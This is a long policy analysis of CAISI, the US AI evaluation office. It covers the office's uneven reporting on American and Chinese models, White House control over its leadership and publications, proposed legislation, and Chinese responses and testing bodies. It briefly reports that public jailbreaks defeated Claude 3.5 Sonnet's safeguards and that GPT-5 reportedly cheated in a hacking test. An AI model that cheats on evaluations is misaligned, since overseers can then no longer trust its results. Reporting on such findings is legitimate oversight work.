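The two governments described Sonnet's failure far more gently than NIST described DeepSeek's. In their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI and UK AISI said that public jailbreaks had worked "in most cases" and that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. They added that a developer may have other protections against misuse and that people often disagree about which requests are harmful. NIST offered no such context for DeepSeek in its 2025 press release, where it connected the security failures to national security.

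Part of this difference is justified. As far as the testers knew, Sonnet was no worse than its contemporaries in 2024, so they had no grounds for singling it out. By September 2025, the American reference models complied with only 8% of malicious requests under the jailbreak that CAISI used, so DeepSeek did stand out. But the gentler report also came from a different administration and had a British co-author. Nobody can separate the effect of nationality from that of the change in government without a critical CAISI report on an American model published since 2025, and there doesn't seem to be one.

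In the other 2024 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the abilities of OpenAI's o1 in biology, hacking and software, but not its safeguards. OpenAI had given them an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. This version also had trouble using tools, so the testers adapted their agent software to help it. It then solved 45% of a set of hacking challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. CAISI's use of Z.ai's custom prompt was similar help, so on this point the office has treated an American and a Chinese developer alike.

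The testers wrote in both reports that their comparisons between models were only an aid to scientific interpretation and "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". They explained that agent software may suit one model better than another. In the Sonnet tests, they had optimized the software for Sonnet to avoid underestimating how dangerous it was. The same caution would apply to a ranking of American and Chinese models. CAISI's technical staff included a similar disclaimer in the first DeepSeek report, but NIST left it out of the press release.

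Anthropic and OpenAI also received the initial findings before they released their models. The public got the Sonnet report four weeks after the model's release. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment mentions no advance notice to Z.ai. Notice would have been less useful to Z.ai, because the weights were already public when the tests ended and the company couldn't recall them.

The office has published unfavorable findings about American models too. Besides the Sonnet report, it has posted about how easily attackers hijacked an earlier Claude model and how GPT-5 cheated in a hacking test. Some of these findings are as damaging as those about DeepSeek, but no American model has been the subject of a press release like the one from 2025.

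Outsiders can't easily find out what standard American models have to meet now. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By contrast, CAISI lists the benchmarks and settings it used on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in a public appendix.

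The imbalance may have grown in 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described an order in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 still came out in July.

### What Chinese developers disclose

Chinese developers publish very little about the safety of their own models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had a result at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The companies had presumably disclosed something about the other 13, but no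 results specific to those models.

The companies may have tested many of these models in private. The count also gives a minor variant from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026, so the share may be higher for the models people actually use. The SemiAnalysis count is strong evidence that Chinese developers disclose little, but it doesn't show how much less they disclose than their American rivals, because the article has no equivalent figure for American companies. Just Security says that American developers publish extensive documentation and Chinese ones don't, which is probably right for the leading companies.

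The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute, has tested Chinese models and found high risks in some of them. It mostly reported the results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Those results don't tell a user much about whether a specific model, such as GLM-5.2, is safe. CAISI has likewise tested American models far more than it has published results that name them.

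UK AISI's evaluations have been uneven in the opposite direction from CAISI's. According to an article in Just Security, UK AISI has existed since 2023 but published only on American systems until 2026, and its first standalone assessment of a Chinese model was of Kimi K3. The official who wrote the article thinks international AI policy experts gave China "a free pass".

Lack of access can't fully explain why UK AISI concentrated on American models, because it could have downloaded DeepSeek's weights as easily as CAISI did. It more likely chose American models because they were the most capable and their developers offered early access. Few people would take this as a sign of British hostility to America. CAISI deserves the same benefit of the doubt where it has ordinary reasons for concentrating on one country's models.

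### Is the difference due to access or bias?

Unequal access explains most of the differences between how CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and American models. CAISI can't run GPT-5.5 on its own servers, and it has no agreement with Z.ai that would let it inspect the filters on Z.ai's service. The exception is CAISI's decision not to run the safeguard tests on American models without their filters, since it had unfiltered versions of two of them.

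Access also explains some of the secrecy about American models. A report on an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans or a weakness it hasn't fixed. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer that expects public embarrassment can stop cooperating. Private testing can still protect the public if the developer fixes what CAISI finds. NIST says that the agreements support voluntary product improvements and that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which CAISI could not get as an ordinary customer.

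A public warning does more good for an open-weight Chinese model, because thousands of users may already have copies that the developer can't repair, and the developer has probably published no safety results. This is a sound reason to publish more about Chinese models than about American ones.

CAISI publishes almost nothing about American models that are already on sale, though it could test them as a customer and give the developer time to fix any faults before publishing, much as it did with Sonnet in 2024. American companies' own safety reports are a poor substitute, because each company is describing its own product. Whatever CAISI's motive, readers see a long public list of faults in Chinese models and a short one for American models, and they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from CAISI's choice of what to publish.

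American open-weight models can help test the two explanations. CAISI can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, examine its safeguards and publish the results without any company's permission. If access were the whole reason for the imbalance, CAISI would probably have published reports on American open models too. It used gpt-oss as a reference in 2025, but it doesn't appear to have published a separate report on it or any other American open-weight model.

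CAISI could reasonably reply that gpt-oss was weaker than DeepSeek V3.1 on most benchmarks and that it makes sense for a small office to examine the most capable open models first. But a simpler explanation is that the AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and includes no such instruction for American ones. The choice of which models to report on is therefore biased by design, even where CAISI's measurements are fair.

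## Who controls the evaluator and what it may publish?

The commerce secretary is formally in charge of CAISI, but during 2026 White House officials seem to have gained more and more influence over its staff and publications. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. There is much stronger evidence that political appointees decide who leads the office and whether and when it publishes its results.

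Unnamed officials are the source for much of this, so the table separates what the government has confirmed from what it hasn't:

| Date | Event | Basis for the account | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Commerce holds back test results on DeepSeek's R1 | A former State Department official who saw it | None |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the director's job within days | Commerce confirmed the change, unnamed sources gave the reason | The department chose someone else |
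| May 2026 | An announcement about testing agreements disappears | A reporter's check of the website | None |
| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing reports | Unnamed sources | None that addresses the order |
| July 2026 | Director Chris Fall resigns | Commerce confirmed it | The appointment was always temporary |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to take in three senior CAISI officials | An unnamed White House official | Poor coordination with Commerce, according to the same official |
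| November 2026 | News emerges that CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials | None |

### The results on R1 that stayed inside

CAISI, then still the US AI Safety Institute, tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders remained undecided, according to a former State Department official writing in Just Security. CAISI first published its scores for R1 on 30 September, about eight months after the test.

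The official led AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time and saw the delay firsthand, but was less well placed to know what caused it inside Commerce. The official also wants the government to restrict Chinese models, and so had reason to be impatient.

The account describes indecision rather than suppression, and the circumstances fit that. A new administration had just taken office, and the Senate had not yet confirmed Lutnick. The AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, was six months away. If the results were bad for DeepSeek, the delay spared the company bad publicity just as R1 was making it famous, which a government eager to embarrass Chinese developers would have been unlikely to do.

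The delay suggests that CAISI's technical staff could not publish on their own authority. It also wasn't technically necessary. The same official points out that CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days in July 2026, and attributes the faster release to clear direction from above.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He held the job for four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

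Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department instead selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but gave no reason for the change.

In a harsher account, the Washington Post reported that Burns had been asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The two accounts agree on the outcome but differ on whether Burns had started the job.

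The reported motive is plausible because the administration was already fighting Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

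A government could reasonably object to a director from Anthropic because he would have a conflict of interest when overseeing tests of models from his former employer and its competitors, including the Chinese ones. But a rule against such conflicts would also have covered Burns's time at OpenAI, and it would have been awkward for Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. If the Post's sources are right, the objection was specifically to Anthropic, which had fallen out with the administration. That would be political interference in an appointment, though unrelated to China.

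Fall's departure is better documented but harder to interpret. The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that he was resigning after three months, and said that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, called him the next director and did not mention a limited term. Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick that the White House had reportedly ousted both men. Axios and MeriTalk describe Fall's departure as a resignation, and nobody has publicly produced evidence that he was forced out.

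The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but according to ABC News, CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Raman, a former engineering dean who had joined NIST only three weeks before Fall left, was running both NIST and CAISI. In June, while Fall was still director, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. After he left, the office had no full-time head to argue for resuming publication.

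### The missing announcement

Between the two departures, a NIST announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Published on 5 May 2026, it said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. By the afternoon of 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House responded to a request for comment.

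The announcement disclosed that developers often provide CAISI with models that have weakened or missing safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A security official might have preferred not to publicize either fact, but removing the page could not keep the agreements secret because newspapers had already reported them.

A quarrel over who should be in charge of AI testing may also explain the deletion. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* places it in a three-way fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who wanted to leave the industry alone, though this context doesn't prove a motive. The agreements seem to have survived, since Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models as before.

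### An order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relies on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. CAISI could still test models and share results with other agencies.

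The White House has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Cairncross doesn't work for the Commerce Department, so formally he was giving instructions to another department's office. His authority may have come from Lutnick, who had invited him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to manage CAISI jointly, according to a senior Commerce official cited in a story by The Information that Reuters relayed in October. The official dated the invitation to about April, the month in which Burns arrived and left. If that is accurate, Lutnick willingly shared control of the office with the White House, and Cairncross was already one of its managers when he helped to silence it.

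The White House was divided. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a June clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the leading figure among advisers friendlier to the industry. Security officials may want fewer reports because they fear helping attackers, while the industry's allies may want to spare American companies bad publicity. Either motive leads to silence about American models, regardless of what these officials and advisers think of Chinese ones.

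Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In his letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick only a copy, which suggests he thought the decision was theirs rather than Lutnick's.

Budd argued for publication because open findings help other researchers and companies find weaknesses in AI, and because CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. Both of the CAISI evaluations he cited were of DeepSeek models, and he praised the work for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". His argument is therefore partly about national advantage. CAISI could serve that aim by publishing only about China, although his request covered frontier models in general. No reply from Cairncross or Kratsios appears to be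 public.

### Who tests models under the June executive order?

The order that the pause was tied to is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Budd's letter and the Brennan Center's analysis set out its main terms:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must build a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at hacking.
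- The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- The director of the NSA decides when the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers.
- Developers may volunteer a model for testing for up to 30 days before they release it more widely. An earlier draft had 90 days, which Trump rejected.
- The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role in designing the classified process.

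Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI still has some role, however. Transformer wrote in July that it was reportedly going to be "crucial" to the voluntary testing standards, and Reuters said in October that it had a role in the government's framework for testing models before release. It is hard to tell how large that role is. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new process were confidential, and CBS News found in September that the finished framework had still not been published.

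Moving the tests to security agencies does not protect them from political influence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It adds that the NSA's leaders were purged for political reasons in 2025, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead such work. CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington.

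The order may also widen the gap between what the public learns about American and Chinese models. Developers submit their models voluntarily, and Moonshot is unlikely to give an unreleased one to the NSA, so the classified process will deal mostly with American models. CAISI will still be able to download Chinese open-weight models, test them and publish the results, if officials let it. The government could then have good evidence about both countries' models but publish only the evidence about Chinese ones.

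### The case for secrecy

According to Gizmodo's summary, the officials who stopped the reports worried that criminals or hostile states could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker choose a model and decide what to ask it for. If the model is about to be released, the report might also expose a weakness before the developer has fixed it.

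Classified tests, like other held-out benchmarks, are also harder for developers to train their models on. The NSA may also be able to test models on software flaws that the public doesn't know about, which would be impossible in a published test.

These arguments justify withholding attack methods and unrepaired faults, but not everything. In 2024 the office gave Anthropic its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then published them with figures on how often the safeguards had failed. Secrecy also achieves less for an open-weight model, because attackers can download and test it themselves, while many businesses considering it can't. Attackers gain nothing from learning how often a model repeats party talking points or what it costs to run.

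CAISI's publications weaken the argument for a blanket ban. In July, a month after the reported order, its assessment of GLM-5.2 included a hacking score for Mythos Preview, one of the models that had alarmed officials. Somebody evidently decided that the score was safe to publish, and if it was, a short public summary of CAISI's results on an American model should often be safe too.

The pause was reportedly meant to last only while officials implemented the executive order, and the White House finished the testing framework in August. By November, the reports had not resumed and the government had not explained why. The order may still have been only partly in effect, but without an end date it is hard to tell whether the pause is temporary.

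### What came out after June

The halt was partial. NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and CAISI and UK AISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 the same month. Both models are Chinese. CAISI appears to have published no reports on American models since the June order, although it still used American models for comparison.

The order may have covered only American models, or only models that CAISI had received under its agreements with developers. But the Journal's story, as Gizmodo relays it, was about CAISI's reviews in general, and Budd took it to threaten the reports on China. The order may instead have covered all of CAISI's reviews, with officials approving the two July reports as exceptions, perhaps because the models were available to anyone or because Congress had complained. That would mean someone outside CAISI was choosing which reports the public could see.

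That person was not choosing only bad news about China. The GLM-5.2 assessment was mixed, while the Kimi K3 assessment was more worrying because of its findings about hacking.

By November CAISI was no longer publishing any evaluations, according to ABC News. By then the halt also covered Chinese models, which would be unexpected if the office served mainly to disparage them.

### Closer to the White House

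In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the president's staff make decisions about AI. The Information did not name the three officials. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had commented when Reuters relayed the story.

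The Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November describes a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. The two former government officials behind this account withheld their names to protect people still working there. The reports may well describe the same change at different stages, but neither confirms the other, and nobody has published a document setting out the new lines of authority.

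The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. It said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

Some people who welcome the move told the AP that it could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's advice is not binding, so the office might well gain from being closer to decision-makers, and a president's staff are entitled to direct an executive branch agency. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped instead for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would make policy in the public's interest.

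The informality is a problem whichever side is right. If Raman is acting director in name while his staff take instructions from the White House, Congress can't easily find out who shelved a report or hold that person to account, whereas a formal transfer would at least leave a record.

Under the new chain of command, the officials who can release or withhold CAISI's comparisons with China would also have the job of helping American AI win. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar and told him to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the country's lead. CAISI already had a mandate to promote American technology.

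### Has anyone changed a finding?

No one quoted in these accounts, named or unnamed, accuses an official of altering a CAISI score or ordering the staff to reach a particular conclusion. The critics in the AP's article fear that officials could alter or mute findings in the future.

CAISI's published work gives some reassurance. On 1 May 2026, about a week after Burns's removal, NIST published CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on most of the benchmarks compared. CAISI's respectful assessment of GLM-5.2 came out after the June order. If officials were rewriting CAISI's results to favor American companies, they would probably have changed these two first.

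This evidence covers only published reports. If former officials fear that speaking openly would cause trouble for current staff, the lack of complaints from those staff is weaker evidence than it would be in an office where people could talk freely.

Officials may also have had little need to change findings, since they could ignore them. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which it attributed to a struggle for influence among Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. The Brennan Center writes that another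 company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards had apparently prompted the order.

Doubts about political control apply less to the measurements in a CAISI report on a Chinese model than to the reports CAISI hasn't published. A company choosing between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 can reasonably use CAISI's measurements of Kimi K3, but it can't infer that CAISI found nothing wrong with GPT-5.5, because officials may have withheld that result.

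### Bills to put CAISI into law

Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law, which is why Lutnick could rename and redirect it by announcement, even though ABC News calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Transformer, whose main funder is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, described two attempts in July 2026 to give CAISI a basis in law.

The more modest bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in the last week of June. It would write CAISI's present role into law and allow CAISI up to $20 million a year. Supporters wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another Commerce Department office or become a separate agency within the department.

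Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors of AI models. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Most Democrats objected to that provision, which left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors were trying to pass pieces of it separately.

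Some members of the science committee have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department, according to Transformer's sources. They reason that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American companies' products. The same conflict affects comparisons with foreign products. The Defense Department is unlikely to judge Chinese AI more neutrally, though it would have less interest in American companies' sales.

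Funding also affects independence because an office that can barely cover its work depends on the goodwill of whoever can provide more money. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. The former State Department official writing in Just Security thinks $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing program, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

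Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again. A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI or quietly drop its duties. But as Transformer describes it, the AI Security and Innovation Act mainly secures the work that CAISI already does. A future director could still lose the job in four days, as Burns did, and officials could still hold back reports, unless Congress also limits the grounds for dismissing a director and says who decides on publication.

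## How has Beijing answered, and does it test American models?

Beijing does not appear to have answered any of CAISI's reports on Chinese models. Chinese officials have accused Washington of politicizing technology and suppressing Chinese AI companies, but they were responding to other things, mostly accusations that those companies had copied American models. They are not known to have disputed any score CAISI published. China's ministries have their own testing programs, which concentrate on Chinese models, and no ministry appears to have published an evaluation of an American one.

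### What Chinese officials were responding to

| Date | Speaker | Subject | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | Worldwide attention to DeepSeek | China opposes drawing ideological lines |
| 26 June 2025 | Zhang Xiaogang, Defense Ministry | A US official's claim that DeepSeek helps China's military | "Slander and smear" |
| April 2026 | Chinese embassy in Washington | A White House memo on the copying of American models | The US is suppressing Chinese companies without justification |
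| 23 July 2026 | Lin Jian, Foreign Ministry | A claim that Moonshot copied Anthropic's technology | China opposes politicizing technology and trade |
| 27 July 2026 | Commerce Ministry | Threatened sanctions over copying | The US is practicing "AI hegemony" |
| 9 September 2026 | Mao Ning, Foreign Ministry | A US security advisory on copying | The accusations are groundless |
| 9 September 2026 | Commerce Ministry | The same advisory | The US is suppressing competition |

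The two statements from 2025 came before CAISI's first report on a Chinese model. *China opposes drawing ideological lines*, from the state newspaper Global Times (2025), reports Guo's answer to a general question about DeepSeek's success. *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) describes Zhang rejecting a Reuters story. The embassy's complaint, which Michigan Public (2026) carried, was about a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised to find ways to punish companies that extract capabilities from American models.

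Lin Jian was answering Kratsios, who had accused Moonshot the day before of secretly copying Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3. His remarks are the easiest to mistake for a reply to an evaluation, because CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of the model the day he spoke. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV (凤凰卫视) had Lin's answer online at 18:20 Beijing time, in *美方指控中国人工智能企业抄袭，外交部回应* (2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) went up at 20:00.

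The Commerce Ministry's July statement addressed distillation, the kind of copying at issue. The ministry said Washington's threats lacked a factual or legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* reported that the ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. Georgetown University researchers who translated the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, noted that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

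The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the September advisory (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, among others, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation (Associated Press, 2026). Mao Ning rejected the accusations but said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI governance within weeks (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*), which may explain why she also called for more cooperation.

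Beijing's denials of distillation, even if true, do not rebut the evaluations, which measure what a model does rather than how its developer built it. CAISI's scores for Kimi K3 would be the same whether or not Moonshot did everything Kratsios alleged.

Beijing may have had little reason to attack the Kimi K3 assessment, because a Chinese official who disputed the result would have been arguing that K3 was more dangerous than CAISI had found. K3 scored 32.2% on the hacking test ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that the result challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models.

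### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

None of the three developers seems to have replied publicly to a CAISI report. The nearest thing to a disagreement over measurement is that DeepSeek's technical report on V4 gave a shorter lag than CAISI did. But that figure was already public when CAISI did its calculation, so DeepSeek was not contesting CAISI's result.

Moonshot agrees with CAISI about the direction of the gap. In its technical report on Kimi K3, the company concedes that the model is behind the strongest closed American models in overall capability, according to Fudan University professor Cai Cuihong, who was interviewed for *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha.cn.

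After CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, Z.ai changed how it released its next model, though it isn't clear whether CAISI influenced the decision. In July CAISI had reported that GLM-5.2, working as an agent, would build attacks when the user didn't state a malicious purpose. On 14 August Z.ai released GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, believed that no Chinese developer had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying open weights.

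These measures address the kind of weakness CAISI had found, but Z.ai may have planned them long before. The weights came out in October, and people who run their own copies can leave out the screening and monitoring. NIST's list of publications includes an entry on GLM-5.3 written after that release, so CAISI's work on Chinese models continued to appear after July despite the reported halt. Z.ai doesn't seem to have responded to that entry either.

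### Do Beijing's complaints fit the evaluations?

Although Chinese officials aimed their complaints at other American actions, the same complaints could apply to CAISI's reports, and some fit quite well.

CAISI's one-sided instructions on propaganda and Lutnick's boast about American dominance support Beijing's charge that the US is politicizing technology. The scores give it little support, because outside testers found much the same lag in capability and political slant in Chinese models. Beijing is also in a poor position to object to political tests of AI, since it requires developers to follow the party line.

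Beijing also often accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security. Cai makes this argument more carefully. The Biden administration described its chip controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few critical technologies, but she says the controls kept expanding as officials added memory chips, equipment and software. Lutnick stretched the idea similarly when he moved from flaws in one company's models to the danger of relying on foreign AI in general.

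Testing whether a model can hack is much harder to dismiss as overreach, particularly since China also treats that ability as sensitive. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on AI cyber tools. The proposal covers 23 technologies and would prohibit generating malicious code and restrict finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

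Beijing's best argument against CAISI would be that it applies a double standard, but Chinese officials have made that charge about distillation, not testing. They could have contrasted the gentle wording of the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with NIST's harsh release on DeepSeek, or asked why CAISI has apparently published no full report on an American model since.

In a September statement, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking technological hegemony and suppressing competition, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). But CAISI's favorable findings about DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost and GLM-5.2's abilities don't fit a simple plan to protect American companies.

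However, CAISI's reports could help to shut out Chinese competitors even if they are accurate. Cai argues that Washington doesn't need to ban Chinese models openly, because it can make them risky and expensive for American companies through procurement rules, legal liability and security advisories.

A Chinese magazine made this point more bluntly when it published a translation of Remler's *Red Lines*, which recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. In the preface, reprinted in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the magazine says that the report does not represent objective fact and that its talk of security threats serves to lobby for the suppression of China. The preface doesn't challenge any particular figure in the report.

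The magazine doesn't mention one practical objection to the 72-hour proposal. CAISI needed about three weeks to evaluate GLM-5.2, including checks of its own setup. In three days, it would probably have to skip such checks or test much less.

### State media prefer other rankings

Chinese media have mostly answered American doubts with more flattering results from private companies. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, published a commentary on the copying accusation a day after the Kimi K3 assessment came out. The commentary, 科技日报's *正听* (2026), argues that no developer could reach K3's performance by copying. Its evidence is that K3 ranked second in the world on Vals AI's index, third on Artificial Analysis's index and first in a web programming test. It also cites Moonshot's technical report, which describes new methods that made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for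 the previous model.

The technical report is reasonable evidence of original engineering, although a developer can invent a new architecture and still train it partly on another model's answers. The rankings are selective, because the commentary bases its argument on K3's performance but leaves out the hacking test on which two governments had just found K3 far behind.

In October several Chinese outlets reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the American lead in AI had fallen to 3%. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), from the news site that interviewed Cai, reports that the estimate was 15% early in the year and 9% in May, and that it fell again after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. That model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of puzzles and other tasks, and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The article includes the analyst's warning that such rankings change,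 but it doesn't mention CAISI.

State media also cite popularity, as NIST did in 2025, but with the opposite result. China Daily's *Chinese AI models gain favor overseas* (2026) reports that in late July developers on the model marketplace OpenRouter processed 14.1 times as much text with Chinese models as with American ones, and that the American company Coinbase had made Chinese models the default for its engineers. The OpenRouter figure is stronger evidence of adoption than NIST's download count because it measures use, but it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

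### Who tests AI models for the Chinese state?

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees at least two testing bodies. One is CAICT, the research institute that mostly withholds the names of the Chinese models it tests. The other is the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which in July 2026 began building a safety benchmark for generative AI because it considered existing frameworks inadequate. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks and assess models on:

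- content safety
- value alignment
- robustness
- fairness
- privacy protection
- trustworthiness

The center plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks it. The tests will look for invented facts, data leaks and vulnerability to jailbreaking. Much of this overlaps with what CAISI or American companies test.

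The two governments would probably disagree most about content safety. Chen's account of the center's notice doesn't define the term, but Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the benchmark will very probably count some criticism of the party as a fault. A model that gave a frank account of the Tiananmen killings could then lose points on that benchmark but do well on CAISI's test of party narratives.

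Both bodies have much the same conflict of interest as CAISI. The industry ministry is responsible for developing China's technology industry, just as the Commerce Department promotes American business. The center also invited companies to help build the benchmark, publishing the invitation one day before applications were due. Industry experts can make a test more realistic, but the companies that help write it may also be graded by it. Such a short deadline also favors companies that already knew about the project.

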